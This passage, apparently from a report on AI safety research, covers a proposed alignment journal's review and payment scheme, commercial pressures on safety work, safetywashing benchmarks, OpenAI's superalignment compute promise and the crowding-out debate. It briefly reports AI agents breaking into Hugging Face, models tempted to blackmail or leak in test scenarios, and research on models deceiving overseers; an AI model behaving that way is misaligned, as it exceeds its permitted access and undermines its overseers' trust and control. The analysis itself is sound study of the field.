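- reports of what researchers found inside a model, if they make no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of what a model can do or tends to do, if they don't advance theory
- new benchmarks and datasets
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- position papers without a strong technical or conceptual contribution

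This would rule out much of the safety research at the three main conferences, where interpretability, robustness and red-teaming are among the largest topics. The editors are also unlikely for now to review work on AI's effects on society, ethics or governance, on how people interact with AI, or on the security of model weights. They would reject Aschenbrenner's essay, which Carlson thought readers had to see, on its subject alone.

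Such strict limits mean the journal can't do much to raise safety's share of AI research. Fifty papers a year would equal about a twentieth of the safety papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026. The journal could have a much larger effect on theory. According to *Whose Safety?*, agent foundations made up only 0.6% of safety papers in 2025, so a few dozen good papers would be a noticeable addition.

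The journal may also help authors meet arXiv's new rule that position papers in computer science must pass peer review before being posted. The editors normally require a public preprint, but they make an exception for types of paper that the appropriate repository won't take. An author could therefore get a conceptual argument accepted by the journal and then post it on arXiv, if arXiv's moderators recognise the journal's review.

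### Reviews that readers can see

When a journal accepts a paper, readers usually learn only that it passed review. Conferences such as ICLR publish the whole discussion, but readers have to work through objections that the authors may have answered later. The founders of the Alignment Journal also think people are less honest and more defensive when they argue in public.

They propose to keep the discussion confidential and publish a "reviewer abstract" beside each accepted paper's own abstract. One reviewer writes it and can use anything from the discussion. It should explain the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who would benefit from reading it. The paper's authors don't have to agree with it, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't persuade the reviewer or editor to change something they object to.

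The founders tried this at ODYSSEY, the second ILIAD conference, in Berkeley in August 2025. Reviewers were instructed to describe a paper's faults instead of calling it weak, with a suggested length of 150 to 500 words. The founders had expected conflict with authors but reported very little.

Three published examples show how much a reviewer can add. One paper offered a mathematical model of how AI systems improve as they grow. According to its abstract, general abilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale". The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, explained that nothing in the model learns. The authors had calculated how best to divide a system's fixed capacity between specialised and general circuits, leaving out training, data and computing power. Saurous added that they hadn't explained why so many general circuits appear at once, and that it was unclear which values of the model's parameters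 were realistic. A government adviser who read only the abstract could have taken the paper as evidence that dangerous abilities will appear without warning, but would learn from Saurous's review that the result was about an idealised system.

The second and third reviewers said things that authors rarely say about their own papers. The second, who stayed anonymous, called a result about very wide neural networks a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known work. The third, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, reviewed a paper on when an ideal decision-maker would choose to keep its own way of making decisions. He warned that its theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic".

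The founders chose these examples, so other reviewer abstracts may be worse. Readers won't see a reviewer abstract for any paper the journal rejects, even if the reviewers found a serious error in the paper. Herrmann's abstract is clear, but it would be difficult for someone who had never studied decision theory.

### Paying reviewers

Careful reviews take time, and most journals and conferences don't pay for it. The founders of the Alignment Journal expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. They gave one possible schedule, which works out as

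payment = *q* × (100 + 20*p*) + 100*w* + 300*a*

where *p* is the number of pages without appendices and *w* is the number of weeks by which the review beats a four-week deadline. The multiplier *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for a standard one, and *a* is 1 if the reviewer also writes the reviewer abstract and 0 otherwise. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered one week early, would earn 100 + 400 + 100, or $600.

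| Review | 10-page paper | 20-page paper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the deadline | $300 | $500 |
| Standard, one week early | $400 | $600 |
| Standard, three weeks early | $600 | $800 |
| Excellent, on the deadline | $600 | $1,000 |
| Excellent, two weeks early, with the reviewer abstract | $1,100 | $1,500 |

For a 20-page paper, the payment schedule pays more for quality than for speed. Even a standard review delivered on the first day would earn only $900, less than an excellent one that took the full four weeks. But for a 10-page paper, a reviewer could earn the same $600 for a standard review written in one week as for an excellent one written in four, and many would choose the faster option. The founders say they will adjust the payments as they learn, and could fix this by raising the base rate for short papers or cutting the speed bonus.

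The founders think spending an average of about $3,000 per paper on reviews would be reasonable. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so the reviews would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost. That is a small price if the reviewers catch a serious mistake, but the total would grow with every submission reviewed, including those the journal later rejected.

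ODYSSEY's organisers also tested paying reviewers, with a simpler pay schedule. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the reviewer abstract. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, and cost around $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply after the conference.

We can learn very little from this about whether payment works. There was no unpaid group for comparison, and the conference gave reviewers a deadline that could explain their early speed. As of April 2026, the organisers hadn't sent the payments or asked participants what they thought of them. The previous year's proceedings are also a poor baseline. They took more than eight months, according to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, but the organisers had also assigned papers to reviewers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their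 expertise. The organisers planned to change several other parts of the process along with payment, so any of these changes could have caused an improvement.

A better test would be to offer reviewers payment for half the papers, chosen at random, and compare the speed and quality of reviews between the two halves. With so few submissions, a small or moderate effect might take years to detect.

Payment could also cause problems. The founders worry that people might quarrel over which reviews are excellent, that editors might favour their friends, and that academics might see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some of the best-qualified people couldn't accept payment, including many government scientists and foreign students on education visas. The founders would let them direct the money to a charity, but concede that this is a much weaker incentive.

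The low cost of AI reviews also raises the question of whether $3,000 is worth spending. The Alignment Journal has described a trial at AAAI's 2026 conference in which AI reviewed each of 22,977 submissions for under $1 per paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and finding technical errors was among the AI reviews' biggest advantages. But the AI reviews were weak at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only 13.8% of reviewers said that one had changed their evaluation.

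Those results suggest using software to check for errors and paying people to judge a paper's insight and value, two of the journal's three criteria. The founders plan something similar. They want software to flag checkable mistakes before review, and reviewers would see an AI report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't shape their first opinion.

### Would outsiders trust it?

People who opposed a separate journal in 2021 mostly accepted that alignment research needed better review, but they feared that the journal would cut its authors off from the rest of AI. One commenter on *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* warned that a journal could isolate safety research further and make mainstream academic careers harder. A respondent to *Idea*, an earlier proposal for an open-access safety journal, feared that AI researchers would come to see safety as "that fringe field"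 with its own publication.

An older journal on artificial general intelligence, unrelated to Carlson's, set a discouraging precedent. It had published some safety research, but a commenter had heard safety researchers say that a paper published there probably wasn't worth reading. If safety researchers themselves treat publication in a journal as a bad sign, it is unlikely to impress other researchers.

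The founders of the Alignment Journal want it to identify the best alignment research for funders and for researchers in neighbouring fields, who can't easily tell a good forum post from a bad one. They also plan to recruit reviewers from those fields. The journal's staff are developing software that suggests suitable experts who have no citations or colleagues in common with a paper's authors. Paying reviewers may also help, since sceptics would then have less reason to feel that reviewing for an unknown journal is a waste of time.

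Other features, however, tie the Alignment Journal to the existing AI safety movement. Anyone can volunteer to review a paper, but the volunteers will probably be people who already care about alignment. The money also comes largely from within the movement. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund provided the journal's first year of funding and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave further support, while NTT Research, a company laboratory, has helped in kind. The journal's parent organisation, Principles of Intelligence, also runs a fellowship and the ILIAD conferences. None of this makes the reviews unreliable, but a critic who thinks the field is too insular won't take its funders' approval as independent evidence.

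Some of the editors have reputations outside alignment research. Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind is known for his work on reinforcement learning, and Andrew Saxe of University College London is a theoretical neuroscientist. Another editor, Vanessa Kosoy, is a former research associate at MIRI. The advisers include Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and also works on safety at OpenAI. Some mathematicians should be willing to look at a paper because of these names. But everyone listed here chose to work on an alignment journal, so their involvement doesn't show what researchers who doubt the subject's importance would think.

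How much a journal's approval can persuade a doubter depends on what it certifies. A mathematician who considers superintelligence a fantasy, or has no opinion about AI, can still confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, so the journal's preference for theory is an advantage. But a paper could meet the third criterion, value to alignment researchers, and still seem pointless to everyone else. The reviewer abstract helps by giving reasons, so that readers can accept the proof and reject the assumptions.

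But most AI researchers are also hard to reach with theory. Those who rated introductions to AI safety for Gates often asked for empirical evidence and objected to speculation. Even a well-reviewed theorem about ideal agents may not interest someone who trains language models. The journal seems more likely to persuade mathematicians, economists and philosophers than the average NeurIPS author.

Another commenter in 2021 thought a journal would be a mistake at the time but might make sense later, and gave rough conditions. Safety would have to produce three to ten times as many papers a year as causal inference research did then. Several professors with strong reputations would have to want to edit the journal, and more than 20 great papers a year would have to be failing to get into top AI journals. There would also have to be a better than 20% chance that someone else would start a similar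 but worse journal within three years.

Some of this has changed in the journal's favour. The three main conferences accepted 31 safety papers in 2021 and 744 in 2025, and professors at MIT and Stanford are now among the editors. Carlson's journal shows that other people were willing to start one. The condition about rejected papers matters most, and growth at conferences doesn't show whether it is met, because those 744 papers were all accepted. The number of strong submissions the journal receives once it is open to everyone will be better evidence.

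Another objection from 2021 was that many alignment researchers had chosen their subjects because academia neglected them, so they and their funders would move on if a journal made those subjects respectable. That might be bad for the journal, but it would suit the advocates, because other academics would then be doing the work.

The founders of the Alignment Journal have promised to publish aggregate data on their review process. The most useful figures would be how many reviewers had never worked on alignment and how often those reviewers disagreed with specialists about the same paper. Later, anyone could search the papers that cite the journal and count how many come from authors with no link to a safety organisation or funder. The same kind of search found such a link in only 16% of the safety papers at the 2026 conferences.

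## How do commercial priorities compete with safety?

AI companies pay for a lot of safety research, but they have more reason to fund work that improves next year's product than to fund work that might prevent a catastrophe. They also influence researchers they don't employ, because they hire many of the people universities train, own most of the computers that can train the largest models, and decide which of their own results outsiders can read.

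### Hiring, computing power and publication

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the growing role of companies in AI research. Eastwood summarises their results in *Study*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. Roughly 70% of people with a PhD in AI took jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Companies were also hiring eight times as many AI researchers away from university faculties as in 2006.

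This leaves fewer professors to train the next generation. Ahmed told Eastwood that it also affects researchers who stay at universities, because postdoctoral researchers tend to follow industry's lead when companies set the benchmarks. Pay has since risen much further. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Meta reportedly offered leading researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. In May 2023, the US government announced $140 million for seven national AI research institutes, an average of $20 million each, or a fifth of one such bonus.

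A safety researcher who moves to a company may still work on safety, possibly with far better models. But managers can move that researcher to other work, which a university can't easily do to a professor.

Computing power gives companies influence even over people who turn down their job offers. The *Science* paper found that 96% of the largest models came from industry in 2021, and that industry's models were on average 29 times as big as academic ones. Google spent about $1.5 billion on its subsidiary DeepMind in 2019, as much as all US government agencies outside defence allocated to AI in 2021. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) attributes almost all of the training runs that used the most computing power to industry.

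Researchers can study ideal agents with pen and paper despite this gap, but they can't ignore it if they want to know whether the most capable models deceive their overseers, because a small model may not show the behaviour at all. Thompson gave a similar example from fairness research, where one way to audit a company's model is to build another model and compare the two, which few universities have the resources to do. Companies have helped academics by giving away software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, but academics still need chips to run it on.

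The *Science* paper reported that the share of papers at leading conferences with a company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Newer counts suggest that the rise has ended. At the five conferences covered by *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, the share peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen noticeably by 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded 11% of papers at top conferences in 2020 and 9% in 2022. But *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that joint papers by companies and universities had grown in both number and share since about 2017. These three findings could all be right if companies now publish fewer papers without university co-authors.

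Companies are publishing less, but they may not be doing less research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that, as AI became more profitable, companies may have grown reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. The papers they still release are at least as well documented as academic ones. In 378 comparisons of how often each group shared things like code and data, company papers came out ahead in 200 and academic papers in 177, a difference that chance could explain. Outsiders can therefore check published company papers about as easily as academic ones, but they can't check the research that companies don't publish.

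### How much of what companies publish is about safety?

The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) tried to measure safety's share of company publications. The blogger collected the titles of posts on two company blogs and of papers in Google DeepMind's index. A language model estimated the probability that each title was about safety, capabilities or something else. The blogger counted a title as safety if its probability of being about safety rounded up to 1, and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

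| Company | Publications counted | Years | Trend in safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 | Rising |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 | Falling |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | From 2023 | Rising slightly |

The fall at Anthropic surprised the blogger, who concluded that the company owes its reputation for safety mostly to its work around 2023. That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. As the blogger concedes, Anthropic's safety research may have kept its share while people working on products such as Claude Code began to post more. The companies also have different standards for what they put on their blogs, and a short post counts as much as a year-long project. Fifty-nine OpenAI posts over ten years average about six a year, so one or two titles could change a year's share considerably.

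Selective publication is a bigger problem. If a company completes 100 research projects, 20 of them on safety, and publishes 15 safety projects and 15 others, safety will make up half of its publications but only a fifth of its projects. Companies have good reason to favor safety work, since publishing it earns goodwill and usually reveals less to competitors. They may also underreport safety research, because some of the results are embarrassing. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind told the blogger that they found it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

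### Why some safety research sells

Companies gain from safety research when it prevents failures that customers notice. Alignment training is the clearest example, since a firm that buys a coding assistant will switch to a competitor if the assistant doesn't follow instructions.

A company has less commercial reason to fund research on controlling systems much more intelligent than people. No customer has such a system, so none will complain that the controls are inadequate. If the research succeeds, competitors will benefit from any results the company publishes. If the company neglects it and a catastrophe follows, the company can lose no more than it is worth, while everyone else bears the rest of the damage. Sales figures don't reflect that damage, though the company's managers may still care a great deal about it.

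A safety problem can become commercially important as products change. Few customers had reason to care whether a chatbot would pursue its own aims if left alone for hours, but a firm that gives an agent access to its files obviously does. This became easier to see in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### When a safety score measures capability

Customers want capable models, so companies have a reason to present improvements in capability as improvements in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how easily companies could do this by checking whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the ones that do well on everything.

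They first gave each model a capability score. They collected its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and rescaled each benchmark so that its average was 0 and its variance was 1. They then combined the rescaled results:

*c* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are one model's rescaled results and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are weights that are the same for every model. Principal component analysis, a standard method, finds the weights that best capture how the models differ. For chat models, this single score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the benchmarks.

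Next they ranked the models by capability and compared that ranking with the models' ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed, so the most capable model is the least safe. For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
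|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
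| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer a user wants | −0.67 |

A company could therefore expect better results on the first four benchmarks just by training a bigger model, and could advertise those results as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used one such benchmark, a part of the bias test BBQ, as a safety measure. Scores on that part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, and BBQ's creators had included it only for contrast with the real test.

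Critics also object to how researchers measure alignment. If alignment means satisfying people's preferences, and those preferences are mostly about summaries, code and copy-editing, then better alignment is hard to distinguish from a better product. Critics call this "business alignment". Researchers have used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, in experiments on scalable oversight, so the criticism covers that topic too. Alignment training and scalable oversight together make up about 27% of the safety papers at the three main conferences since 2019. Many of those papers may use other measures, but a count of safety papers doesn't show which ones do.

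A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. Ren and colleagues argue only that safety research should achieve something that ordinary development wouldn't. Their method can't show why safety and capability scores rise together. Companies that spend the most on training may also spend the most on safety, so some of the improvement may be due to safety work.

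The way researchers calculate a score can matter as much as the test itself. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 0.955 correlation with accuracy, while another measure calculated from the same answers had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two methods on one model, but it is misleading when a company uses it to compare a new model with an old one.

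Later studies support the general warning, though they also show how unstable such correlations can be. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines precision (the fraction of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the fraction of unsafe records that it catches). If a fraction *p* of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, which gives

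F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

In R-Judge, *p* is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69 without reading any of the records. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often models correctly recognised safe records as safe. This rate had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across their first nine models, but 0.16 across 20 models. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their exact figures may not hold for other models either.

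Benchmarks that test what a model chooses to do, rather than what it knows, seem less open to safetywashing. Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models behaved somewhat worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information. *PropensityBench* (2025) found little relation between models' general capability and their inclination to use dangerous capabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were both among the more capable models, but Gemini was one of the most inclined to behave dangerously and Claude one of the least. *PropensityBench* measured capability using the successor to Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer. Ren and colleagues had examined Chatbot Arena as a test of alignment the year before.

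The criticism has influenced how safety researchers design tests. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) cites safetywashing as a reason to separate honesty from accuracy. A model is accurate if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes, so a knowledgeable model can still lie.

### OpenAI's superalignment promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align superintelligent systems. This safety research had no immediate customers, but OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of its computing power to the team, according to Shapira's opinion piece that month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Shapira argued that the company should instead stop building such systems.

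Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller amount from the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Quartz, summarising the report, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's questions.

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more chips. If the total had doubled, the team's share would have fallen to 10%. One source told Fortune that OpenAI had never explained how to spread the 20% over time.

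| Possible meaning | Team's share of the July 2023 computing power |
|---|---|
| The full amount every year | 20% in each of four years |
| An even split | 5% in each of four years |
| Most of it at the end | 1% or 2% in each of the first three years, then the rest |

daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later investigation by the *New Yorker*, which put the team's actual share at 1–2%. On the last interpretation, OpenAI could have said that it was on schedule. But in May 2024, ten months into the four years, Sutskever and Leike resigned. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research, so any large final payment could no longer go to the team.

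OpenAI may have counted safety work elsewhere in the company towards the promise. The sources were anonymous, and some may have been unhappy about losing an internal argument. Still, Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and at least eight more safety researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left by August, according to Fortune (2024). A team that has to ask for chips every quarter competes with products that bring in money now. The promise could have protected the team from this if OpenAI had set annual amounts and let someone outside the company check them.

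Two non-profit watchdogs later compiled "The OpenAI Files", a report based on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. According to Fortune (2025), the report questioned OpenAI's commitment to safety as the company moved towards a more profit-driven structure.

### What employees say

More people from AI companies spoke publicly after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, published video interviews with current and former AI company staff on frominside.ai. Seetharaman writes in *Les chercheurs en IA mettent en garde les entreprises qui se précipitent*, the French version of her Reuters report, that employees said laboratories value people who build new models more than people who urge caution.

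One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said that companies should be developing AI very carefully but were racing as if blindfolded. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, put it at about 50%, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

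The people Palisade interviewed know how their employers treat them, but they aren't a representative sample of company staff. Palisade recorded 22 interviews and had published 12 when Smartmania wrote about them. It acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that most who agreed had something to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented. Staff who think their company handles risk well had less reason to take part. The interviews are good evidence that some safety researchers feel undervalued. Figures on pay, promotions and computing budgets would be better evidence of what companies reward, but only the companies have them.

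The interviews also show why some worried people stay and others leave. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee from Anthropic, had left the company because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) reports that at least 24 employees of the two companies told Axios in November 2026 that researchers couldn't control the most advanced models. Some thought executives didn't grasp how large the risk was. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model from the public while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe". The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address the complaint about executives.

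Executives often explain their priorities by pointing to competitors. If one company pauses to do more safety research and the others don't, it may lose customers and influence, and the world may be no safer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes company leaders and researchers who want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint on everyone. In a July letter quoted by Fortune (2026), employees had also asked for an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible.

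Irving doesn't accept this explanation. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Both sides have a point. A company that stopped entirely would probably lose its position, but one that gave a safety team the chips it had promised would lose much less. Competition can explain why a company doesn't stop, but it is a weaker excuse for breaking a promise the company chose to make during the same race.

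### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

Some critics don't believe the companies are worried at all. In 2026 Anthropic said that AI systems might be close to building their own successors, and that companies, itself included, should be ready for a coordinated slowdown. Scientific American reported the statement under the headline "Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced."

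Some critics suspect that AI companies' warnings about their products also serve as advertising, because saying that the next model might outwit everyone tells investors that it will be extremely capable. Another suspicion is that large companies want strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them, an example of what economists call regulatory capture. Critics often make both arguments, but the first doesn't require that companies want strict rules. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, for instance, warned that talk of doomsday could attract investment and weaken the case for regulation.

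Company staff interviewed by Palisade answered the charge of marketing by telling Reuters that their fears were sincere. Coxon quit his job, as did Robert O'Callahan, who had been helping Google design faster AI chips and thought AI was already progressing too fast. Their resignations also count against the charge, since people seldom resign to promote a former employer's products. But one interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

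The newsletter thezvi, whose author is himself worried about AI, says that companies discourage current employees from discussing existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. It argues that a company using such fears as marketing would want its staff to spread them. This is a good answer to the idea that employees are following a script, but a weaker defence of executives. A company might want its chief executive to deliver a carefully worded warning without wanting an engineer to tell reporters that the latest model is out of control.

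People with nothing to sell share some of the concern. Wiener published his warning in 1960, long before these companies existed. The 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed included researchers at Princeton, Berkeley and Stanford as well as at companies. According to The Attack Surface, a newsletter that discusses the interviews, the industry has a history of overpromising and every incentive to exaggerate, but it is no longer safe to dismiss self-improving AI as hype.

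Insiders who warn about AI can be sincere and still be wrong. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took the insiders seriously because they see models before the public does, but called their vague warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Outsiders would learn more from test results or access to the models than from more warnings.

Anthropic also plans to tell potential investors in its stock market flotation that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to Seetharaman. Companies routinely list risks so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't told, so the warning is only weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere about the danger or that it is using the danger as marketing.

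The rules a company asks for are a better guide to whether it is seeking an advantage. A compulsory test costing $10 million would barely affect a company that spends billions on computing, but it could ruin a start-up. A limit on the size of training runs would affect the largest companies first. Anthropic's proposed slowdown is more like the limit, since it would restrict Anthropic too. But the proposal depends on competitors agreeing, and until they agree, Anthropic can support it without giving anything up.

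## Does attention to catastrophic risk crowd out other work?

Some people who study the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation, accuse safety advocates of drawing attention away from it. Neither experiments on the public nor the laws governments have passed give this charge much support. Among researchers, the best evidence shows that people who work on safety and ethics seldom write papers with each other, but that doesn't mean either group has taken anything from the other.

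Critics charge that present harms receive less attention than they would have if nobody had warned of catastrophe. This is hard to test because we can't observe how much attention they would have received without the warnings. Research on biased software could be growing quickly, but more slowly than it otherwise would have. It could also be shrinking for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction.

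Crowding out is more plausible for legislatures and researchers than for the public. People can worry about two things at once, but a legislature has limited time in each session, and a researcher who spends a year studying deceptive models can't spend that year studying hiring software. However, the strongest evidence is about the public.

### Experiments on the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not vary between groups.

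Participants in the first and third experiments rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second and third rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average ratings.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
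| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only three changes in the table were statistically significant: both increases for existential harm and the 0.18 increase for immediate harm in Study 1. So the headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, a little more worried about present harms.

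The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that fits the claim that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out other work, and it narrowly missed significance. Study 3 was larger and didn't replicate it. The P-value in Study 3 implies that the true effect there was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible. Participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them.

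Reading five headlines once is very different from living through years of news coverage. Participants could also give both kinds of harm the highest score, so the ratings didn't force them to choose. Since the charge is about limited attention, a better test would ask people to divide a fixed budget between problems, or to name the most important ones, as McCombs and Shaw asked voters to do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, says the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

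### Laws and political attention

Critics who say that catastrophic risk distracts policymakers often suspect companies of encouraging the distraction. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which held off regulation by asking for more evidence of harm. It argues that AI executives have found a new way to do this, by directing attention to possible threats. An opinion article in Scientific American urged policymakers to rely instead on research into harms such as the disempowerment of poor people and heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families.

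*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) tries to set out the full argument. In its reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by attracting investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies frame those debates around the future, and leading politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

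They found little evidence for any of the four steps. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for that, and probably for much of the new fear as well. Executives in other industries have also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. As for politicians, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

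These examples show that politicians hadn't forgotten present harms, but not how much more they would have done about them if nobody had mentioned extinction. California's legislature had still spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for FLI, which campaigns on existential risk. But the paper also concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing toxic and biased text from training data might help with present harms but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

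The amount of political attention to AI also isn't fixed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of Congress proposed 88 bills on AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before. Fourteen of the state bills became law, and many of these dealt with specific current uses of AI, such as law enforcement and deepfakes in political advertising. Because attention to AI grew so much, new interest in catastrophic risk could have drawn attention away from subjects other than AI.

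Hatz and colleagues also surveyed random samples of elected local officials, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. During the second survey, leading scientists and executives signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Across the two surveys, majorities expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation in the coming decades, and support for regulating AI rose between them. These results would be surprising if officials had become preoccupied with extinction. But they are only indirect evidence, because ChatGPT came out between the surveys and the researchers did not record which warnings the officials had read.

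A government can also pay attention to present harms while thinking about them as safety advocates do. On 1 November 2023, during the UK's AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) objected that the speech still based policy on the idea of "safe AI". Counting bills can't test this objection, because it concerns which aspects of AI become prominent. An official who thinks of discrimination as a safety defect may ask engineers to repair the software without asking whether the government should use it at all.

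### Two communities of researchers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the three main conferences, five language-processing venues and three meetings on ethics or trustworthy AI. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

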